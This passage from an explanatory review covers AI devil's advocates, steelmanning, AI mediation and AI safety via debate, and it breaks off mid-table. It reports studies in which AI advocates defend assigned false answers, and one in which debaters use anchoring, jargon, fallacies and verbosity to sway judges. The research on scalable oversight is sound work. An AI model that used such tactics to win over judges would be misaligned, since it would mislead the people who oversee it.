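The juniors' greater satisfaction also doesn't show that they had more influence. Across all versions of the experiment, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. The decisions had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether any decisions improved.

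### From hiring committees to public disputes

The best-supported part of the mechanism is that disagreement gets people to share and discuss more information. Most of the evidence for this comes from sincere disagreement between people, and the facilitator experiment adds a little for AI. The evidence that disagreement widens a group's search is weaker. Some student groups chose a pilot whom no member had preferred, but they too disagreed sincerely, and Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned dissent produced fewer good ideas. It is still unclear whether an AI objection can stop a group from agreeing too soon.

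Contested public claims differ from hidden profiles in ways that could weaken even the best-supported effect. In a hiring task, the group's members already have the missing facts between them, and everyone agrees on how to judge an answer. In an argument about whether vitamin C prevents colds, the important evidence is in published trials that perhaps nobody in the group has read. An AI advocate could supply that evidence, but it would be informing the group rather than drawing out what its members know. Some public decisions are closer to the hiring task. On a panel discussing whether to ban cars from a city centre, a shopkeeper, a nurse and a bus driver may each know something the others don't. But after sharing it, they may still disagree about how much convenience matters. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

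Participants in the hiring experiments also had no stake in Candidate A. They could earn a bonus for the right answer and lost nothing by changing their minds. People who have argued for a political view in front of friends may treat an objection as an attack and defend themselves, as people did with the human devil's advocates.

The prevailing view is also often right. On a true-or-false claim, an advocate that always opposes the user argues for a falsehood whenever the user is correct. In the COVID-19 consultancy sessions described earlier, opposition changed the minds of 75% of participants who were wrong, but also of 51% of those who were right. At those rates, constant opposition would improve accuracy only for people who start out right less than about 60% of the time. People who start out right 70% of the time would lose about 13 percentage points of accuracy.

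People would probably change their minds less often if they knew the AI had been told to disagree. That would reduce the harm, but the advocate would also correct fewer mistakes. An assistant could instead object only when the evidence is against the user, or give both sides an advocate, as in debate.

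## Steelmanning the view one rejects

A devil's advocate may use any argument that damages the favoured view, including arguments nobody believes. Steelmanning is stricter, because the people who hold the opposing view must be able to accept the statement as theirs. Suppose someone opposes lowering the voting age to 16 and asks an assistant why anybody supports it. A weak answer would be:

> Supporters think teenagers are as wise as adults, and some of them just want more votes for the left.

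A strong answer would be:

> Supporters of lowering the voting age to 16 point out that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, and that no adult has to pass a test of political knowledge to vote. They also expect more people to get into the habit of voting if their first election comes while they still live at home. They don't claim that 16-year-olds have an adult's experience.

Both answers oppose the person's view, but few supporters of voting at 16 would endorse the weak one. A devil's advocate could use either answer, or could argue that if 16-year-olds can vote then 12-year-olds should too, which most supporters would reject.

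A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes steelmanning as making an argument as true as possible, but the truest argument for a conclusion may be one that its supporters have never considered. The essay *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* argues instead for describing an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, as in the ideological Turing test. In the comments on the essay, one reader replies that steelmanning is for working out the question at issue, not for understanding the other person. Both aims are reasonable, but an assistant that improves an argument should say so, so that the user doesn't credit opponents with reasons they don't have.

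Steelmanning a view also differs from presenting both sides as equal, because the best case for it can still be a poor one. Readers may wrongly infer that the evidence is evenly split. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* warns of people who treat arguments as much stronger than they are and accept them without understanding the reasons.

### Considering the opposite

The closest evidence from debiasing research concerns a simpler exercise, in which people consider how the opposite of their belief could be true. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this exercise with asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The exercise reduced bias more in both experiments, one in which people evaluated new evidence on social issues and one in which they tested their impressions of someone's personality. One explanation is that people who are asked to be fair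 usually think they already are, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The materials are more like an AI steelman, since the reader doesn't have to come up with the other side unaided. The alternative may not need to be the exact opposite. In the three experiments in *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining any plausible alternative could reduce bias by getting people to imagine several outcomes. An opponent of lowering the voting age to 16 might therefore benefit from considering a lower age for local elections only.

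Coming up with the other side's case can backfire when it is hard. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and most of them learned who had won. Some then listed ways in which the losers could have won. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, the average estimates of the actual winner's chances were:

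| What students knew and did | Winner's estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for 10 alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to find ten alternatives struggled and apparently concluded that the losers never had much of a chance. Even the easy version didn't reduce the bias significantly compared with listing nothing. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire for a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. An assistant that asks for ten reasons why the user might be wrong could therefore leave the user more confident. An assistant that writes the opposing case itself avoids this problem, but the user then doesn't have to do the thinking.

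It is less clear that the exercise leads people to the right answer. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment on police investigations, researchers encouraged some of the 293 participants to try to falsify their own beliefs. Those participants did not rate an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately, perhaps because the instructions were too brief. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found a modest benefit for people who had seen a misleadingly high starting figure. Considering the opposite lowered how likely they said they were to use a supplier again from 74% to 68%, but did not change their ratings of its service.

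### Hearing the other side's case or making it

An assistant can state the opposing case for a user or have the user argue it. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared these options in a study of 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Most (469) argued with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, either for their own view while the chatbot opposed it or against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The other 58 wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

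The chatbot either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. It offered some participants a £1 bonus for arguing well. Conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes. Two weeks later, 350 people returned and repeated the task on a new issue.

The researchers expected arguing the rejected side to work better here, because students in classroom debates had become less polarised after doing so, but at first it worked worse. The table compares each kind of conversation with the matching essay, in standard deviations.

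| Outcome straight after the task | Argued own view with AI | Argued opposing view with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rating opponents closer to one's own side | 0.33 better (p = 0.058) | No clear difference |
| Moving towards the other side on the issue | 0.43 further | No clear difference |
| Self-reported grasp of the other side's perspective | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |

Zhu and colleagues suspect that when people argued against their own view, an eloquent chatbot defending that view discouraged them from reconsidering it. About 17% of these people never argued the assigned side. The group's ratings of the two political sides moved closer together after a friendlier discussion than after a debate, by 0.26 standard deviations. The bonus did not improve those ratings, but people in this group reported a better grasp of the other side's perspective when they could earn it.

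Most of these effects did not last. At the start of the second session, people who had argued their own view showed no lasting improvement in how they rated opponents. But they were rating opponents on a new issue, so any improvement in feelings about the original opponents may have lasted longer. Political intolerance fell during the first session but had returned to its earlier level by the second.

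The possible exception is people's general tendency to take other perspectives. It didn't rise significantly during either session among those who argued the opposing view, but it rose slightly between sessions. The researchers compare this to a "sleeper effect", in which people forget the chatbot's replies sooner than their own arguments. But the finding was exploratory, the comparison included only ten essay writers, and the change over the whole study was not statistically significant. The result justifies a larger trial, but it isn't enough to justify assigning everyone the opposing side.

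Zhu and colleagues call such dialogues open-mindedness exercises, but their results mostly concern feelings, self-reported empathy, tolerance and changes of stance. They did not test whether people could state the opposing view accurately or whether their new stance was better supported. The chatbot's arguments weren't necessarily steelmen either, since it opened with a provocative remark and, in debates, kept trying to win.

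A related experiment suggests that an AI exercise may add little when people are about to meet real opponents. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance reported slightly more empathy for opponents (0.15 standard deviations) and a better understanding of their reasons (0.17) than people who did a fixed exercise. After a group discussion, the difference in empathy remained, but the two conditions were similar on most other outcomes.

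### Mediating between people who disagree

An AI system can also help real opponents understand each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three ways to reword a message before sending it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. People accepted a rewording two-thirds of the time.

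Restating someone's point resembles steelmanning, because that person can object if the restatement is wrong. But restatements made up only about 30% of the accepted suggestions, and the experiment did not measure their effect separately.

People whose partners used the assistant felt more understood and respected, by about 4 percentage points. They also became more willing to respect political opponents and hear them out, by 2.5 points overall and about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned prompts. The assistant's users became more tolerant too, but did not rate the conversation more highly. Neither person changed their views on gun policy more than people in ordinary conversations did, and the researchers found no effects nearly three months later. The experiment did not address whether anyone's beliefs about guns became more accurate.

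In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used an AI system to help people reach agreement. They named it the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. The system works in four steps.

1. Around five people privately write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
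2. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted votes to select statements.
3. The participants rank the selected statements and privately criticise the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements using the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

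Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. People can therefore prefer a statement that represents the group's views no more faithfully than the alternative.

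The criticisms gave participants a chance to correct the machine. In the three main sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. A further experiment showed that this wasn't just because they had put more work into it, since statements that took account of the criticisms also ranked higher than statements from a version of the machine that wasn't given them. People in the minority made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones.

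Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups, unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than the AI.

However, greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew more often than the minority did, and majorities can be wrong. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the usual expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so an ill-informed group could end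 up endorsing an ill-informed statement.

Later work questions whether endorsement is a sufficient goal, even for deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on several critiques to argue that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. Other researchers have tried to broaden discussions instead of settling them. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added new arguments to group chats. When the bot was openly labelled as an AI moderator, participants produced about 8% more distinct arguments than those in groups without it. A wider range gives people more to consider, but some of the added arguments may be bad.

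### A strong case for a false claim

The main objection to steelmanning is that a strong case for a false claim may persuade people to believe it. In the conversations where people argued their own view, the chatbot moved them towards the side they had rejected, which lends the objection some support. If the same happened with factual claims, people who were right would move towards a falsehood. Accuracy isn't a complete safeguard, since GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories in the experiments described earlier even when told to use only accurate claims.

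Considering the other side may also moderate people's views without making them more discerning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible reasons. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may become less certain and choose a middle answer.

Whether lowering people's confidence helps depends on how overconfident they were. Suppose people are 90% sure that a claim is false, and a steelman lowers their confidence to 70%. If the claim is false, their Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.09. If it is true, their score improves from 0.81 to 0.49. On average, the steelman helps if people who are 90% sure are right less than 80% of the time, and harms if they are right more often. A doctor who is 99% sure that vaccines don't cause autism is not overconfident, so a steelman that lowered the doctor's confidence would make that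 judgment less accurate.

The objection is weaker in disputes about values, where there may be no false answer to adopt. But a moving case for letting 16-year-olds vote could still mislead someone about how many teenagers would vote.

An assistant can pair a faithful statement of the rejected view with an assessment of the evidence. For someone who dismisses vitamin C as useless against colds, it could present the trials with marathon runners and soldiers as believers would, then add that the tablets don't prevent colds in most other people. Believers could accept the description of their evidence, and the reader would also learn to whom it applies. False balance would instead give both cases equal weight and leave the reader to guess which has better support.

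The assessment may not undo all of the persuasion. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 58% of 876 people shifted towards a piece of misinformation, and 42% of the full sample still held a shifted opinion after the retraction. A detailed rebuttal may do better than a retraction, since a corrective conversation in the conspiracy experiments left belief below its starting point. Putting the assessment next to the argument would also make sense, so that readers don't have to revise a belief they have just formed. An incorrect assessment would still mislead people, as would any incorrect fact-check.

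None of the experiments on AI dialogue and mediation above tested this pairing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the work on the Habermas Machine, explains that the original design deliberately did not address the quality of the evidence behind people's opinions. It proposes adding an AI expert that draws on vetted material or searches the web, to help individuals before they deliberate or to help the whole group. It also warns that this expert could silence minority views or steer people to a predetermined conclusion.

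A direct test would need four groups of participants, all judging the same true and false claims twice. Between the two rounds, each group would see a steelman, an assessment, both, or neither. People who hold the opposing views would rate whether each steelman was faithful and whether participants could restate it fairly afterwards. Showing both would be worth the extra length if participants who saw both understood their opponents as well as those who saw only the steelman, and told true claims from false ones as well as those who saw only the assessment.

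## Debate between two AI advocates

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge decides which side is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A strong case for a false claim does the most damage when nobody answers it. In a debate, each system has the job of attacking the other's arguments, so the judge doesn't have to spot a misleading one alone.

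### How a debate works

The debates that Rahman and colleagues ran on COVID-19 claims had five steps.

1. The judge reads a claim, calls it true or false, and states a level of confidence.
2. One AI system argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false. Both have reference sources to cite.
3. The judge can question either system, ask for clarification or point out a problem.
4. The systems and the judge repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have completed three rounds.
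5. The judge gives a final answer, a new level of confidence and written reasons.

Consultancy also has three rounds but only one AI system, which is assigned the wrong answer half the time. The system makes its case, answers the judge's questions and then presents its final evidence.

Suppose an AI consultant argues that vitamin C prevents colds, citing the ski-school trial, which found 45% fewer colds. A judge who had never heard of the trial would struggle to think of a good question about it. In a debate, a second AI could reply that the trial covered only skiing children, and that trials with more than 10,000 ordinary people found almost no effect. The judge would then see the first AI either try to explain those trials away or change the subject.

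The case for debate assumes that lies are harder to defend than truths. A system defending a falsehood has to keep its story consistent with the evidence and its own earlier answers, while its opponent needs to find only one serious flaw. If so, the surest way to win is to argue for the truth. But exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

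### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

A study with only one advocate can test part of this assumption. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who was told to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong.

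Some falsehoods were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size. The answer is day nine, and AI advisers that had to argue for day five gave up the position in 54% of conversations. But most false answers were much easier to defend, and on 11 of the 30 questions no AI adviser conceded.

The last experiment compared human advisers with GPT-5. In the final conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Human advisers won people over 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% of the time when they argued for the wrong one. The corresponding rates for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. GPT-5's smaller gap between right and wrong answers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060), and the experiment was too small to establish that the gap differs between humans and GPT-5. Human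 advisers did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer that they had themselves rejected, persuading 26% of participants.

Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that the AI advisers' advantage depended on the listener's initial confidence. The table gives the estimated chance that the adviser changed the listener's answer.

| Listener's first answer | Adviser argues for | Listener 50% confident | Listener 90% confident |
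|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The right answer | 83% | 77% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Advantage for the truth | | 1 point | 17 points |

Confidence made people harder to persuade, and this effect was much larger when they were right than when they were wrong. That is encouraging for correcting confident mistakes, although participants were answering puzzles, not defending beliefs they had already argued for in front of friends. Unsure listeners, however, accepted an adviser's false answer about as readily as a true one.

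The analysis was exploratory and measured only how well each position does when nobody argues against it. Supporters of debate would say the unsure listener is the person who needs a second advocate.

### Debate and consultancy on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a second advocate helps. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The advocates ran on GPT-4o, now several generations old, and argued about 121 claims. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

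Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also led to better Brier scores (0.231 against 0.335), although judges remained overconfident after both procedures.

The next table breaks down the results by the judges' general beliefs. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how many of the judges who started out right ended up wrong, and how many who started out wrong ended up right.

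| Judges and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 25% | 49% |

Debate and consultancy each corrected a little under half of judges' wrong answers. However, judges abandoned 31% of their right answers overall under consultancy, compared with 15% under debate. A second advocate therefore seems to help mainly by making judges less likely to be talked out of a right answer.

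Debate did the most to protect correct answers among unsure judges, who are most at risk from a single adviser. Among judges who started out right but reported no more than 40% confidence, 41% gave up their answer under consultancy and 12% did so under debate. The groups were small, but supporters of debate would predict this pattern from the results on unsure listeners. Differences in the evidence presented may help explain it. Two AI models that classified the arguments found that advocates cited conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of debates, compared with roughly half of consultancies.

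The benefit of debate is less certain for sceptical judges. They too lost fewer right answers under debate, and their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test for a difference between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

Each judge handled several claims, so 448 sessions are weaker evidence than 448 separate people would be. The results from human judges also cover only one subject. Rahman and colleagues ran debates on climate claims too, but only with AI judges.

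### Unfamiliar science and a fresh group of judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a second team (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer advocates and different claims. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and collected 507 human judgments across five procedures. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

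Each person judged a single pair of opposing statements. One pair disagreed about whether American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Unlike the judges of the COVID-19 claims, they could not question the debaters. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, in three turns of up to 100 words, so neither could gain an advantage by replying last.

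| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Group vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

As in the COVID-19 experiment, debate produced a significant gain in accuracy and consultancy did not. But the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so answering at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, come from only about 90 and 80 people, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The result supports Rahman and colleagues' finding but adds little certainty about the size of the benefit.

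The question on a related subtopic tested whether people had learned anything beyond the point under debate. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Someone who now accepted that supersonic airliners had existed should find this easier.

The data from Carro and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the benefit carried over to related questions. People who answered the related questions did not do significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues drew their conclusion because these people were about as accurate as those who answered the original question, but that comparison is compatible with a difference of 13 to 15 points in either direction.

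### Several judges, and judges that aren't human

Human accuracy was highest with weighted voting, in which each judge's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence. Carro and colleagues used judgments that people had already made after reading debates to work out what groups of those people would have decided, rather than running a separate experiment.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often. After a debate, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Plain voting did nearly as well as weighted voting, so most of the benefit may come from having several judges. In groups that discussed the question after the debate, accuracy did not improve. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

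AI judges are much cheaper than people, so debate would be far easier to use on a large scale if it helped them too, but it helped only some of them. Among judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. In other tests, the researchers instructed AI judges to adopt a general belief, which was false in half the cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by seven to ten points after debate, while the other three commercial models hardly changed. Three small open models lost an average of 8 to 11 points, depending on how the researchers instilled the belief.

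These results seem to conflict with the COVID-19 experiment, in which AI judges with human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But a judge can score well after a debate because it already knew the answer. Carro and colleagues suspect that their AI judges had learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be misled by it.

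Earlier research fits this explanation. Short debates did not help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. If this explanation is right, debate works mainly by supplying information the judge lacks, and it should help less as the judge knows more.

### A more demanding rival

Consultancy is easy to beat, because following a consultant that is wrong half the time is no better than tossing a coin. A judge who ignored it completely would have done slightly better in both experiments. The design is useful to researchers because it produces many cases in which the AI is wrong and imitates a capable system that nobody can trust. But most people who ask an assistant about a contested claim are not using a system instructed to defend a random answer.

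The COVID-19 data allow a rough estimate of how debate would compare with a better adviser. Judges finished at 84% accuracy when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right with probability q, their expected accuracy is:

> 84% × q + 37% × (1 − q)

When q is about 0.70, this equals the 70% accuracy that judges reached after debate. With a consultant that was right 85% of the time, judges would reach about 77%, about 7 points higher than after debate. On news headlines, the GPT-5.1 fact-checker described earlier was about as accurate as this hypothetical consultant.

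The estimate assumes that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to an unreliable one, and that the adviser's mistakes would not cluster on the claims people find hardest. Even so, it shows how much the result depends on what debate is compared with. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues compared debate with an accurate fact-check, so a developer can't use their results to choose which of the two to build.

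Researchers led by Modulo Research came closer to that comparison in two experiments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI system that was right about 75% of the time and told them it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, in effect a one-round debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model, but their improvement over their initial accuracy was not significantly larger. The model alone was 75% accurate. People who read both arguments ended with worse Brier scores, probably because the others trusted a model that was usually right.

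When the model was wrong, though, people who had read both sides were significantly more accurate than people who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but like the COVID-19 results, it suggests that an opposing argument is most useful as protection against a bad adviser. If the adviser is usually right, there are fewer mistakes to protect against, and doubting its correct answers can cancel the gain.

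The other experiment tested research advice, not debate. It gave 106 freelancers much more time, with 48 questions spread over several weeks and about 20 minutes of web research for each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. The list made no overall difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to favour evidence for what they already believe. An AI answer can therefore influence research that people intend as an independent check.

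The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with opposing arguments as preliminary and limits its conclusions to the simple procedures tested, so these experiments do not show that debate fails. A full debate over several rounds might do better, because each side could answer the other. But in 2025 the researchers knew of no published experiment in which a procedure of this kind had helped human judges more than a modern model that chose an answer and argued for it.

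### Rhetoric that sways the judge

A debater can correct an opponent's false statement, but may not be able to undo the effect of a persuasive style. Liu and colleagues tested this with debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story, and the judges read only the debate.

In most versions, one side used a tactic that exploits a known weakness in human judgment:

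- Anchoring returns to early information so that it colours everything that follows.
- Jargon makes an argument sound expert without adding any substance.
- Fallacies are errors of reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case.
- Verbosity makes an argument longer, since people may take length for quality.

The researchers gave each tactic to the truthful side in some debates and the untruthful side in others. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

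Together, the tactics shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for verbosity. None was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which tactics work.

The size of the effect partly reflects how Liu and colleagues chose their debates. They tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if the tactic swayed at least one model and none moved the other way. Ordinary rhetoric might have less influence. But rewarding an AI system for winning debates could similarly select for tactics that sway judges. The tactics also appeared on only one side, and some of their advantage might cancel out if both sides used them equally well.

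Speaking order may matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the two in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Having both sides write at the same time, as in the debates on unfamiliar science, would remove most of any effect of speaking order.

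Averaged over both orders, the judges did barely better than chance at choosing between the two suspects. So judges can do little better than guess even when both advocates stay within the facts, at least when the rival suspect is one many readers of the original story had wrongly accused.

Recognising a tactic may offer some protection. Only 30% of judges who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. Of these judges, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Judges' focus may matter too. Among those who explained their decision, judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Sharper readers may simply be more likely to look for physical evidence and to solve the mysteries, so reminding others to look for it might not help them. Liu and colleagues suggest testing such reminders, as well as checklists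 that ask judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they pick a winner.

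## Socratic questioning in place of answers

Debate seems to help mainly by giving the judge information they lacked. A Socratic assistant withholds the answer and asks questions meant to help people judge a claim better with what they already know.

A Socratic question should draw a person's attention to a gap in their reasoning and lead them to work out the missing step. Because the resulting reason is their own, they should hold it more firmly than one from somebody else. Suppose someone who believes vitamin C prevents colds says that they took it all last winter and never caught one. An assistant could ask, "Might you have stayed well without it?" The person may remember an earlier winter with no tablets and no colds, and realise that one healthy winter is weak evidence that vitamin C works.

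The middle step has the best support. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) cites research on "self-explanation", which found that learners who explained material to themselves understood it and solved problems better than those who were given the explanation. But those learners were studying material, not defending beliefs, and understanding an idea better isn't the same as holding it more firmly. People can also fill a gap in an argument with a bad reason and become attached to it.

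A hard question could backfire if someone who can't think of an objection concludes that there isn't one. In the hindsight experiment described earlier, students who struggled to list alternatives similarly became surer of the actual outcome.

### Three kinds of question

Socratic questions differ in what a person needs in order to answer them.

| What the question does | Example | What the person needs |
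|---|---|---|
| Points to a flaw in a visible argument | "You took vitamin C and stayed well. Does it follow that the tablets kept you well?" | Only the argument |
| Asks for a missing fact | "How many colds did people on a placebo catch in the trials?" | Knowledge of the trials, or time to find them |
| Prompts general reflection | "What would change your mind?" | Some idea of what good evidence would look like |

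The same question can affect people differently. Asking "How do you know?" might remind a doctor of a clinical trial, but lead most other people to admit that they don't know.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) presents a finer scheme for MAIKE, a chatbot that questions students about their essays. Its questions probe the meaning of a statement, its assumptions, its evidence, its consequences, other viewpoints, or whether the student is asking the right question. MAIKE generates eight candidate questions for each essay and selects one, based first on whether it addresses a weakness in the essay and then on whether the student can answer it without outside research. The second criterion steers MAIKE away from asking about missing facts.

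### Flaws that readers can see but overlook

A question about a visible flaw can be useful because readers often miss such flaws. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of online comments. They rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones when the comments had no label, but only 0.42 points higher when a label attributed them to a human. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people scored about 14.5% lower at identifying fallacies after a language model had rewritten the arguments to be more emotional.

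Much of the later work on Socratic assistants builds on an experiment in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. The experiment compared no feedback, explanations from an AI system that was always correct, and questions that the researchers made from the same kind of information.

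One item reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* is the argument that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because a British equality bill from 2010 was eventually repealed. The AI feedback was a question about whether the failure of one bill meant that other government actions would fail too. A reader can see the flaw in the argument without knowing British law.

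People recognised flawed statements significantly better when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of an argument that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing. According to the magazine, half of the participants accepted the argument as logical, but 70% spotted the overgeneralisation when the AI asked about it. The difference is large, but a single example may not be typical.

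This comparison tests form more fairly than most, because both the questions and the explanations drew on the AI's analysis of the statement. The system was never wrong, so participants who saw its explanations could have scored perfectly by following them, but participants did better with questions, which left them to finish the reasoning themselves.

The result concerns flawed statements, so general suspicion could explain some of the gain. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* also reports that the questions made people want to check more sources, which could reflect better judgment or just more doubt. The feedback was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant questions a sound argument. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, so someone who sees that one repealed bill proves little still doesn't know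 whether governments can create equality of opportunity.

### Questions for people who lack the facts

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested questioning on people who needed a factual answer. They asked 261 participants to search the web and answer one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, only melatonin works.

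One group saw ordinary search results. Another also saw an AI overview at the top of the page that researchers had instructed the AI to get wrong. The last group saw the same wrong overview next to a chatbot called a "copilot", which used Socratic questions to teach habits such as lateral reading and refused to answer the medical question.

| Group | Answered correctly | Opened at least one search result |
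|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| With wrong AI overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
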